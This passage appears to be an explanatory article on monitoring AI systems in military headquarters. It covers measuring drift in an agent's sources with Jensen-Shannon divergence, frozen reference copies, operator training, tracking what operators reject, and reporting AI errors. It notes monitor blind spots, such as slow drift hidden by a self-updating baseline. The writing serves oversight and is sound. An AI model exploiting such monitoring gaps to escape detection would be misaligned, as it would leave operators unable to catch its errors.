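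The mix of sources can change even if the number doesn't. Richard and colleagues cite a framework called MI9 that measures this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the old mix, Q the new one and M the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no sources. Suppose an agent used to take 50 per cent of its information from maps, 30 per cent from satellite images and 20 per cent from intercepted messages, and now takes 70, 10 and 20 per cent. The divergence is only about 0.05, even though the share from satellite images has fallen by two-thirds, which could matter a great deal at a site that has changed. Whether 0.05 should be flagged depends on how much the mix varied in the baseline runs.

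A flag doesn't show that the system has become worse. The agent may be consulting fewer images because clouds have covered the area for a week. Testers therefore need separate baselines for different kinds of task and conditions. The method can also miss a gradual change if the software keeps updating its baseline. An agent that consults 0.1 fewer sources each week would never differ much from the week before, but after 20 weeks it would consult 4 instead of 6. Richard and colleagues also describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly running it on a sample of the live inputs the current system receives. That comparison would reveal the slow change, though the frozen copy may be the one that is wrong if conditions have changed since it was approved.

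Nobody has yet shown that this works in a military headquarters. Richard and colleagues draw on a review of 240 documented testing practices and on expert interviews, not on a trial with a command system. They cite a 2025 study in which monitors of this kind detected four types of anomaly, including changes of goal and jumps in cost, faster than fixed thresholds did. They also say that few deployed systems have any way to detect drift while in service. It is still worth measuring the normal variation first, because otherwise testers can't tell an improvement from luck. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

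### What operators need to know and be allowed to do

Monitoring software can't catch everything, so operators have to do some of the checking. The Department of Defense directive requires the services to certify that weapon operators are trained, and to review that training periodically so that operators understand a system's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Ministry of Defence policy requires training to cover difficult cases in which the system fails and the team has to fall back on other methods. CSET would go further and require people involved in lethal operations to pass an examination for their role.

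A training course at the start of a posting is not enough for operators whose system is updated often. An operator who has learned that a model confuses tractors with tanks may keep discounting its tank reports after an update has fixed the problem. Each update should come with a short note on what has improved, what has worsened and which conditions nobody has tested.

Operators also need the authority to reject what the system recommends, and enough time to do so. Richard and colleagues warn that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. Accepting 99 of every 100 recommendations is reasonable if 99 are right, but if only 90 are right, at least 9 of the accepted recommendations are wrong. The approval rate is the same either way, so Richard and colleagues suggest recording what operators reject and why. Commanders could learn more by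 inserting known errors during exercises. An officer who catches only 5 of 20 inserted errors would probably miss most real ones too.

The American strategy may discourage this kind of doubt, because it bases decisions on which AI systems to fund mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. A unit that stops using a model in snow lowers the model's usage figures, even if stopping is the right decision. The department could avoid this by asking units to record why they switched a system off, and by treating a justified shutdown as information rather than a failure to adopt AI.

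Reporting misses takes more effort than rejecting a bad recommendation, because a crew usually learns of a miss only later, when a hidden vehicle fires or a patrol walks into it. CSET recommends that each unit have an officer who documents AI errors and reports them to a higher authority, much as the services already report accidents. A useful report would list the place, time, weather, sensor, model version and what was really there.

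Error reports from crews can't replace an audit, because a month with few reports may mean either that the model is working well or that crews are too busy to write. But if three crews in one week report errors with the same kind of lorry, testers have good reason to audit the model straight away instead of waiting for the next scheduled check.
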